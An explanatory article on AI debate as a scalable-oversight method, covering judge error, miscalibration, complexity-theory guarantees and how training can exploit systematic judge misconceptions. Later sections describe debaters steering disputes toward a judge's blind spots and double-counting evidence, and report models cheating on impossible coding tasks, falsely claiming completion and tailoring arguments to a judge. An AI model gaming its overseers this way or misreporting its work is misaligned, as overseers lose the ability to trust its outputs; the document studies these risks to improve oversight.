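# AI debate with a flawed or miscalibrated judge

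## The debate game and the ways a judge can be wrong

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors could not answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that a judge of modest ability could therefore supervise systems far more capable than any person.

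Much depends on the judge, and people often misjudge arguments. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a limited judge is good enough as long as the debaters are strong. Others expect training to find the judge's mistakes and teach the debaters to exploit them. Still others would base the verdict on formal proofs or outside evidence instead of human opinion. Who is right depends a good deal on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

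### The rules

Take a laboratory that wants a system for answering physics questions. It has no physicists to spare for the job, so it hires laypeople as judges. One game runs like this:

1. Both debaters see a question. A ball rolls through a C-shaped tube that lies flat on a table: what path does it follow after it leaves the tube?
2. Each debater gives an answer. One answers that the ball goes off in a straight line, the other that it keeps curving for a while. (The rules also allow both to give the same answer.)
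3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. One points out that nothing pushes the ball sideways once it is clear of the tube wall. The other replies that the ball has picked up a turning motion, which takes time to wear off.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which is what "zero-sum" means. If the winner scores +1, the loser scores −1.

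That payoff depends on the truth only through the judge, who works from a plain-language instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." If the judge follows the instruction badly, the agent they choose still receives the full +1.

Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, so two debaters who gain together could agree on a pair of lies that sound consistent. The zero-sum rule gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies.

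### One verdict, two jobs

If the judge prefers the answer in which the ball curves, the immediate harm is small, because only one answer about one ball is wrong. But the laboratory also uses the verdict to train the debaters, so that whatever won becomes more likely in later games. The mistake can then spread to questions that no judge ever looked at.

After training, a debate system may be used without a judge. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described three ways to use the trained debaters. The quickest is to ask the question and use the opening move, which is an answer, without continuing the debate. A slower way is to run perhaps a thousand debates on the same question, with a model of the judge deciding each one, and see which answer tends to win. The person asking can also judge a debate and learn why an answer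 holds up. With the quickest method, the answer carries over any mistakes the lay judges made during training, and no opposing debater can challenge it.

Human verdicts are also too slow and expensive to collect for every training game. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training another model, a reward predictor, on a sample of these verdicts. The predictor reads a transcript and estimates which debater a person would choose, and it judges most of the games. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor can be less capable than the debaters. Irving conceded in the interview that this assumption might fail. If judging takes roughly human-level ability, someone has to align the judge before using it to align the debaters.

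The laboratory can check its predictor by showing the same debates to people and comparing the results. This only measures agreement with people, and a predictor that copied lay judges perfectly would also copy their belief in curving balls. Irving and colleagues note that a model learning from human answers can improve on its training data only by removing *unsystematic* errors. Training on thousands of verdicts averages out one judge's lapse of attention but preserves a belief that most of the judges hold.

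### Where intuition misleads, and where there is none

The belief that the ball will keep curving is a documented mistake. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw each ball's path once nothing held it to the curve. The right answer is a straight line in every case, because a moving body changes direction only when a force acts on it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string. Of the 47 students, 32 had taken a physics course.

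In interviews, some of the students said that the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum", which then fades. Medieval scholars held a similar theory and called this momentum "impetus". McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, concluded that people acquire well-developed pre-Newtonian theories like this one from everyday experience. So a lay judge may already hold a rival theory before hearing the debate about the tube.

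It is less clear how common the error is today. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, gave the tube question to 214 students in introductory physics courses at American universities, after they had studied forces and motion. A smaller share drew curved paths than in 1980, and the share varied between groups of students. Better teaching is one possible reason. But these were all physics students, and a laboratory hiring laypeople would get many judges who have never taken such a course. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021), in *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, see impetus-like answers as the beginnings of a correct understanding. If they are right, an honest debater can build on the error, because a judge who thinks that something keeps the ball going is not so far from the idea of inertia.

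The wording of the question matters a great deal. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 students a clear plastic spiral tube on a level board. When asked about a ball rolling out of the tube, 31 correctly drew a straight path. When asked about water running out of the same tube, 53 did, presumably because they had all seen a garden hose. Getting the water problem right did not reliably help students with the ball, so an honest debater who brings up the hose may not correct a judge's mistake. Among students who were right about the water, 15 of the 26 who saw that problem first also got the ball right, compared with 10 of the 27 who saw the ball first, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up experiment, some students defended their differing answers by explaining that liquids and solids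 move differently, so water would not pick up the curve.

More realistic tasks remove some of these errors. People do badly when they draw the path of a weight cut from a swinging pendulum, but *Tangled Physics*, a paper on how people reason about knots, cites later work in which they did much better at moving a cup to catch the weight in an animation. Other errors persist even in realistic tasks. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes an experiment in which people walked along with a ball and tried to drop it on a target. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball keeps moving forward as it falls. A text debate is more like the drawing task than the cup task.

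Suppose instead that the debaters disagree about a question in quantum mechanics, such as whether the lowest-energy state of an oxygen molecule is a spin singlet or a spin triplet. (It is a triplet.) Nobody has everyday experience of electron spins, so a layperson has no leaning either way and no picture to reason with. This judge needs a different remedy from the judge of the ball, who has a wrong idea rather than none.

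### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from case to case, such as when a judge skims a paragraph or gets tired and mixes up the two debaters. Systematic error goes in the same direction every time on a given kind of question, as with the ball and the tube. The difference matters in practice when several judges vote.

Let each of five judges have the same chance *p* of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, and there are ten ways to pick the three, five ways to pick the four and one way to have all five:

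P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* = 0.7 this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%, so the majority is right more often than any single judge. If five judges share a misconception and each is right only 40% of the time, the sum is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, and the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than any one of them. Adding judges strengthens both effects. With 101 judges, the majority is almost never wrong when *p* = 0.7 and is right about 2% of the time when *p* = 0.4.

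The 40% figure is close to life. In the experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, 39% of the students were right about the ball and 66% about the water. If panels of five such students voted, without hearing any arguments, the majority would be right about 78% of the time on the water and about 30% of the time on the ball. It is the same tube and the same law of motion. (A debate might of course change their minds, in either direction.)

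Average accuracy can hide whether judges make the same mistakes. If every judge gets the same 70% of questions right and the same 30% wrong, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge, however many vote. To distinguish this group from one with ordinary random error, the laboratory has to show the same debate to several judges. Random errors show up as disagreement between judges, but judges who share an error agree, so only someone who already knows the answer can detect it.

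Students' answers on physics tests show such clusters. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* statistically analyzes a standard mechanics test. One group of wrong choices came from two questions about objects on curved paths, and every choice in the group included a force in the direction of motion. Students who were guessing would not produce that pattern.

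Irving and colleagues worried particularly about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. The first possible remedy they list is a majority vote among several judges. By the arithmetic above, voting helps only on questions where fewer than half of the judges go wrong. If most of them believe the ball curves, voting reinforces the bias.

Debaters can also turn scattered errors into concentrated ones. In an early test by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time and its mistakes were fairly scattered. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because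 debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

### Miscalibration

A judge can also be wrong about their own accuracy. Suppose a lay judge reports 90% confidence in each of 100 verdicts, and 60 of them are correct. A laboratory that trusted the reported confidence would expect 10 mistakes and get 40. This is miscalibration, which is separate from accuracy. A judge who reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is no more accurate, but the laboratory can tell how much weight to give the verdicts.

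The judge's confidence matters more if it affects the reward. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge award one debater any score between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite, because a debater who is losing an all-or-nothing game has reason to gamble, perhaps on something misleading. One natural way to set the score is to double the judge's confidence and subtract one. A judge who reports 90% confidence then awards 0.8. A calibrated judge with the same 60% accuracy would report 60% and award 0.2. The overconfident judge therefore gives a training signal four times as strong as its accuracy justifies, on the 40 wrong verdicts as well as the 60 right ones.

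Calibration is also averaged over a set of questions, so a judge can look well calibrated overall while being miscalibrated on particular kinds of question. The students in the spiral-tube experiment were right about 53% of the time across the water and ball questions combined. A judge with that record who claimed 53% confidence on every question would look perfectly calibrated, but would be underconfident about water and overconfident about balls.

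### Missing concepts

The judge of the oxygen molecule question may be unbiased and admit to being lost. If such judges guess, each is right half the time, and a majority vote of five or five hundred does no better because they have no knowledge to pool. But judges may not guess at random. They may picture electrons as little planets, an intuition borrowed from another field, and on some questions that picture will lead every judge to the same wrong answer.

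A judge can sometimes decide a debate correctly without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree on whether the object itself is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that it must be unique. But this works because the step is mechanical, and Irving and colleagues point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise. Much of physics involves such reasoning, for instance when physicists decide that an effect is small enough to ignore.

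A judge who lacks a concept can misunderstand the question before the argument starts. In the 2019 interview, Irving recalled an informal debate between people on whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The judge had some background but knew nothing of that field. Irving was arguing for the truth, but the judge understood his opening statement of the question in a subtly different sense. Nobody noticed, and for the rest of the debate the honest side's case seemed harder to make than it was. Irving concluded that judges should probably speak up during a debate so that the debaters know what they are thinking. He also accepted that the more debaters know about a judge, the better they can identify weaknesses to exploit.

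## The case that a limited judge is enough

Irving and colleagues worried about judges with false beliefs, such as that balls keep curving, but thought a limited judge might still be enough. The debaters can do nearly all the reasoning and leave the judge a very small question. The paper's central hypothesis is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," though this may hold in some settings and fail in others.

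If it does hold, a debater who lies will usually lose to an equally strong opponent, and training will push both debaters towards the truth. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, since both may give the same one. The board game Go offers an analogy. A beginner cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But if a second copy plays against it to the end, the beginner can count the score.

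### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of a judge choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, and the judge likes the idea of somewhere warm. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

A full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination. Each point has objections, which have their own objections, so the complete argument is a tree too large to show to anyone. The debate follows a single path through this tree, and that path is informative because the debaters choose it. Bob wants to win, so he attacks the weakest point he can find in Alice's case. If her case holds up there, it probably holds up elsewhere. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, described this on Daniel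 Filan's podcast AXRP as one debater searching the other's tree for a flawed leaf. If the searcher is good at finding flaws and still ends at a sound leaf, the judge has learned something about the whole tree.

Some of the rules differ from those of ordinary argument. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. The debate also continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure. In the example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali after two statements and of Alaska after three.

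A debater loses if the opponent refutes any one of their points, however good the others were. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find this rule unnatural and would still give a debater credit for a moving argument after the opponent had refuted a duller one. The rule also works poorly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For those, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

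### What a simple judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues backed the intuition with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that reads a statement and answers yes or no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Theorists often use polynomial time as a rough criterion for whether a computation is feasible.

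On its own, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. It can do more if Alice supplies a solution *x* for it to check, in the way that checking a completed sudoku is much easier than completing one. The answer to question *q* is then yes if some *x* passes the check:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

Now let Bob reply with an objection *y*. Alice is right if she has a statement that survives every objection he could raise:

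∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A hundred bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a program confined to them could run for about 10³⁰ steps before repeating itself. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is a problem in PSPACE.

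The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom debate gives the right answer if both debaters play optimally, always making the best available statement. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as a chain of "there is" and "for every" conditions. In the debate, one side makes the "there is" choices and the other makes the "for every" choices.

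An older theorem shows that a single untrusted AI can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But the theorem requires the whole computation in explicit mathematical form, and nobody can write down human judgment that way. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that adding an opponent gets around this, because the 2018 debate theorem still holds when the judge is a black box that answers questions without revealing how. They consider it a drawback that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, at least one of them with a reason to be truthful. They show that a single AI can suffice if the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong human answers.

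Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that supervision need not be the bottleneck. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that PSPACE is the right measure. They think AI systems will probably surpass people more by having learned facts about the world than by sheer computation. They also point out that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists.

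### Halving a simulation

Suppose the physics laboratory asks where a ball will end up after rolling through a long maze of tubes and bumpers, and the answer depends on a simulation with 1,024 small time steps. Each step takes the ball's position and velocity and applies a fixed rule to get the next ones. Everyone agrees on the rule and the starting state. Alice claims a final position and Bob disputes it. The method that Irving and colleagues give for such a dispute goes like this:

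1. Alice states where the ball is, and how fast it is moving, at step 512.
2. If her final answer is false, at least one half of her account must break the rule. Bob says which half.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue until a single step is left.
4. The judge applies the rule once and sees whether Alice's step is correct.

Suppose Alice's account follows the rule up to step 699, breaks it in the move to step 700, and follows it again from there. If Bob chooses the correct half each time, Alice has to state midpoints at steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After these ten halvings, only the move from step 699 to step 700 remains in dispute. A simulation of a million steps would need about twenty halvings.

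Alice gains nothing by changing her story partway through, because a false claim about any stretch forces her to make a false claim about one of its halves. If she was honest from the start, her claim about every half Bob can choose is correct, so he loses.

The method also protects the judge from fatigue. A judge who slips at random once in a thousand steps would check all 1,024 without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²⁴). In the debate, this judge checks one step and is right 99.9% of the time.

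### When the steps are random

The method fails if each step involves chance. For example, water molecules might knock a speck of dust one unit to the left or right at each step, with equal probability. After 1,024 knocks, the speck will typically be about 32 units from where it started. Alice claims it ended up 1,024 units to the right because every knock went that way. However Bob halves the dispute, the judge ends up looking at one knock to the right, which had a 50% chance and seems ordinary. But the chance of all 1,024 knocks going right is one in 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

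Irving and colleagues describe this weakness themselves and leave it unsolved. In the dust example, Bob could win by counting the knocks, but they doubt that every misleading run can be exposed this way. Fixing all the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic again, but they expect that real debaters could not learn to play that version, especially if the system is chaotic. Bob could also present an equally plausible run that leads to a different conclusion, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to an honest Alice.

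### The experiment with handwritten digits

In the 2018 paper's one measured test, the digit-recognition game, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen inked pixels, then kept it fixed. Each debater announced a digit, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then decided which of the two digits looked more likely. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and explored 10,000 continuations before every move, so the test approximated ideal play.

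For every image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge, so the 88.9% accuracy counts only images on which all nine failed. When the judge saw four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Making the liar commit to a digit in advance accounted for about half of this gain in the six-pixel game and more than two thirds in the four-pixel game. When the liar announced nothing and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the theory, in which a liar who cannot adapt the story is easier to catch.

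The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them. Irving and colleagues consider this condition essential, and say that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. They also tried an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything they liked, but each could reveal one real pixel, and lying was extremely difficult. In a debate about physics conducted only in words, one debater can invent a measurement and the other can deny it, but the judge has no equivalent of that pixel to check.

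Later experiments with language models gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate in this setting could beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it, but that the gains were smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding.

### Affordable debaters and judges who disagree

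In the halving game, Bob knows which half is false because he has run the simulation himself. That is easy for 1,024 steps but infeasible for 2¹⁰⁰. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have a winning strategy that no real machine could carry out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debate rules under which an honest debater wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps. The number of questions people have to answer stays constant however large *T* becomes.

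In exchange, the guarantee covers only problems whose answers come with reasoning that people could check in full given enough time, such as a 10,000-line derivation that a team of physicists could verify line by line. Alice writes out the derivation, Bob points to one line, and the judge checks that line against the few it depends on. For other problems, a liar may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the honest debater cannot find in any reasonable time.

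Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges who disagree with one another. They treat the judge as a human oracle, a function that the debaters and the judge can consult on small questions. They suggest thinking of each answer as coming from a person picked at random. Suppose a derivation depends on whether friction is small enough to ignore, and 75% of people would say yes. Alice has to state that percentage. If Bob thinks she has misstated it, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to a sample of people. If he accepts it, the two of them draw the answer at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, and the answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75. For example, 0.81 and 0.47 add up to 1.28, which leaves 0.28, so the answer is yes.

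As long as one debater picks at random, the other cannot steer the result. The same method works for the speck of dust, because Alice has to give each knock a 50% chance of going right and can no longer choose its direction.

Misstatements too small for Bob to notice could still add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *Kε*. The average of a thousand yes-or-no answers easily meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd does not, because changing one answer reverses the result. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*². It does not grow with *T*, which is all the proof has to show, but it can still be large. With the figures used in the proof and *K* = 1, settling a single challenge about a human judgment would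 take roughly 20 million answers.

More recent work has widened the class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that the 2018 rules require Bob to identify which of Alice's supporting claims is false, which can be far harder than making the claims. Their rules let him check one at random. Suppose Alice's conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and she claims that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting it, so checking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is this fragile.

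When a problem breaks down into sturdy arguments of this kind, honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the opponent does. But if each paper's reliability rests on another such argument, and so on for five levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to 1 in 1,024, so the laboratory would have to run thousands of debates.

### How good the judge has to be

All these guarantees assume that the human answers at the bottom of the argument are right, at least on average. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error." They infer from it that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They don't say where the threshold lies. They leave it to experiments to show whether people are above it, and list possible remedies in case they are not. In her interview with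 Filan, Barnes hoped only that people would slightly favor the truth when debaters are evenly matched. Without that, she thought, the outlook for overseeing AI would be bleak in general.

The ball in the C-shaped tube shows how a judge can fail. Suppose Alice says that the ball keeps curving after it leaves the tube. Bob repeatedly halves the dispute until only the first step outside the tube remains, where Alice's ball changes direction with nothing pushing it. A judge who has the rule of motion in writing and trusts it can calculate that she is wrong. But even narrowing the question as far as possible doesn't correct a judge's misconception, so one who relies on intuition still expects the ball to keep curving and declares Alice the winner.

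Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules that can handle answers that vary from person to person, but they leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on particular questions. In slides presenting the work, they list as a future problem that debaters may exploit questions people systematically get wrong.

Even a few wrong verdicts may lead to many more mistakes in training. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 20, that minimum is 200 mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes need not grow much faster than the number of wrong labels. These debate problems are worst cases built for a proof, and nobody knows how close real debates come to them.

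When the judge is not good enough for a question, how the debate fails matters a lot. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question cannot be settled and can defend that admission. Alice might say that a game of Go will last too long to resolve in 100 moves. She then plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly, and if he wins within 100 moves, she was wrong. If debaters did not have to defend such claims, they could plead ignorance about everything. The laboratory would notice if its debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but it might not notice when Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob could not convince the judge that she should have.

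"Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," they write. A lay judge who knows nothing about electron spins may accept that the debate can't settle the oxygen question, and the laboratory then knows to look elsewhere. A judge who is sure that the ball curves has no reason to accept that the debate can't settle the question, so the laboratory records a wrong answer as a right one.

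## The case that training exploits the judge's errors

When the judge picks a wrong answer, the laboratory records it as right and rewards the debater who gave it. Critics of debate argue that because the reward depends on the verdict, debaters learn to win the verdict even when it differs from the truth. Irving and colleagues anticipated this concern and headed one part of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They replied that other ways of training AI by reward can also teach a system to fool whatever assigns the reward.

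### How both debaters learn the same falsehood

Suppose that 70% of the judges side with the curving ball even after hearing a good argument for the straight path. A debater who says "straight" against an opponent who says "curve" wins 30% of the time and averages −0.4 points (0.3 − 0.7). If both give the same answer and argue equally well, each averages 0. The debater's average score is then:

| | Opponent says "straight" | Opponent says "curve" |
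|---|---|---|
| Debater says "straight" | 0 | −0.4 |
| Debater says "curve" | +0.4 | 0 |

"Curve" scores 0.4 more whatever the opponent does. Training therefore pushes both debaters towards it, and once both have adopted it, neither gains by going back to the truth.

Because the rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, both can settle on the judge's mistaken one. The judge then no longer hears the case for the correct answer, and the laboratory may take the debaters' agreement as a good sign.

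Training can also make debaters wrong more often than their judges. Suppose that after a debate, judges were still right only as often as the students in the spiral-tube experiment, 66% of the time about the water and 39% about the ball. Debaters who learned to tell the two questions apart would end up giving the right answer about the water every time and the wrong answer about the ball every time. The result depends only on whether more than half the judges choose the true answer, so debaters would learn to give it if an honest argument persuaded 55% of judges, but not if it persuaded 45%.

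Language models show some of this tendency even without such training. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models that knew the judge's persona tended to choose the side that suited that persona over the side they had favoured beforehand. The judge was another language model, and the design could not measure its accuracy, so the experiment is evidence of how models choose sides but offers little evidence of how often falsehood wins.

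An honest debater may also never get to argue about the judge's mistaken belief. Irving and colleagues point out that Bob's case may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Suppose Bob says that nothing pushes the ball sideways. Alice and the judge both agree, but the judge thinks that a ball can curve without a push. Unless Bob guesses that the judge thinks this, he will spend his turns proving that nothing pushes the ball, which the judge already accepts.

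### Choosing which question the judge answers

A careful laboratory would test its judges first. Suppose it collects 1,000 physics questions from textbooks and daily life, and the judges answer 990 correctly. These questions come from the natural distribution, the mix of questions that people ordinarily meet. Trained debaters put a different mix to the judge, called the induced distribution. They determine the small question on which each debate ends by choosing what to assert and what to contest.

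The debates that trained debaters produce may not resemble the ones in the test. If all ten of the judges' mistakes in the test concerned objects leaving a curved path, and trained debaters steer 40% of their debates to such objects, the same judges will be wrong in 40% of debates. The laboratory can see how often each subject comes up by reading transcripts, but it can't measure how often the judges are right in these debates unless somebody knows the correct answers.

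The halving game shows how easily a debater can steer a dispute toward the judge's errors. Bob narrows the dispute to the step where Alice broke the rule of motion, but Alice chose that step. If the judge errs at random on one step in a thousand, Alice can't exploit the errors because she can't predict them. Suppose instead that each step has a one in a thousand chance of being a kind that the judge always gets wrong. A simulation of 1,024 steps then contains at least one such step 64% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). If a false move at that step would change the ball's final position, Alice makes it. Bob correctly narrows the dispute to that step, and the judge approves the false move.

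The same sum applies to arguments in general. Let the judge err on 1% of steps, and let Alice choose among 100 independent lines of argument, each of which comes down to one step. The chance that at least one of them ends in an error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each line of argument has an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one would work is about 10% with ten lines and over 99% with 500. The debater also has to know which line to pick, but a trained debater has had many verdicts to learn from.

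### What the opponent's replies do to the 63%

So far Bob has had no say in where a line of argument ends. Suppose instead that he has two possible replies to each line, leading to different steps, and can tell which step the judge will get right. Alice then needs a line on which the judge errs after either reply. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.01 × 0.01 for each line, and the chance that at least one of the 100 lines works is about 1%. With three replies, that falls to about 0.01%.

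But a misconception usually causes the judge to err at many steps. If a judge who errs after one of Bob's two replies has a 50% chance of erring after the other, Alice finds a winning line 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). If one false belief causes errors after both replies, the figure returns to 63%.

The result also depends on who chooses last. Suppose Bob has ten possible replies to each of Alice's 100 lines, and Alice can answer each reply with any of 100 further steps. She has a misjudged step available after any one reply 63% of the time, and after all ten replies to a given line about 1% of the time (0.634¹⁰). With 100 lines to choose from, she still has a winning one about 65% of the time, even if the errors are independent. If Bob has twenty replies, her chance drops to about 1%. These are toy numbers, and nobody knows how many independent objections a real debater has, but an opponent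 can remove nearly all of the danger or almost none of it, depending on how many replies he has.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a similar argument about people who review research done by AI. They consider the plan to have AI systems research whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if these systems have no wish to sabotage the work, training them for human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

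Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in a batch of papers and reviewers catch 90 of them. Further training teaches it to avoid nearly everything reviewers object to, so it makes only 12 mistakes in the next batch, and reviewers catch two. The papers are much better, but reviewers still miss ten mistakes, and they have less reason to keep looking because they now find so few.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, a system might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Reviewers may also rush when AI produces a lot of work quickly. As evidence that current systems go wrong on hard tasks, the paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have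 finished such tasks in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The claim that the remaining errors will be concentrated where nobody notices them is a prediction, though a natural one for any system that learns from approval.

### Counting one fact four times

Debaters can also make a judge too confident without saying anything false. Suppose the question is whether a new material conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, and the judge starts at even odds. Alice cites a measurement that is three times as likely if the material does as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 1, so the judge should be 75% sure.

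Alice then cites a press release, a review article and a lecture, all of which report the same measurement. A judge who takes all four reports as independent evidence multiplies the odds each time:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or about 99%

The judge's confidence should still be 75%, because the judge has learned only one fact. At 99% confidence, it would expect about one mistake in 100 such cases but make 25. If Alice's score is twice the judge's confidence minus one, she earns 0.98 instead of the 0.50 that the evidence justifies, so training teaches her to repeat herself.

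Alice has not lied, and 3 to 1 is the correct strength for each report on its own, so Bob would find no overstatement to attack even if she had to state her confidence in each point. He has to show that the four reports have one source, and the judge has to see why that matters.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. An AI system writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper favored that conclusion by 3 to 1 and the papers were independent, together they would favor it by 59,049 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails at once. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that debate in its current forms has no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain judgments that depend on one another. They add that papers can be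 dependent as a group even when no two of them are, so a judge who compares them in pairs could miss the dependence.

### A formal model of when truth wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple model to study when truth wins before a judge who reasons well but has limited patience. In the model, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a question is a rule that turns those features into an answer between 0 and 1. In each round, each debater reveals one feature. Debaters never lie about features, because the judge could check one and penalise the lie. After *N* rounds, the judge makes the best estimate of the answer from the 2*N* features revealed, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate scores higher.

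If the answer to a question depends on at most *N* features, the correct answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. For some questions that depend on *N* + 1 features, the winning answer can be off by 1, the largest possible error, and for others it is off by ½ on average.

Some of these questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge gives each an even chance. An honest debater with five turns can confirm only five of them. If the opponent talks about other things, the judge is left giving the claim a 1 in 32 chance of being true. Irving and colleagues would let the honest debater assert all ten conditions at once and challenge the opponent to name one that fails. Kovařík and Carey left such broad claims out of their model, but think these claims are probably critical to making debate work.

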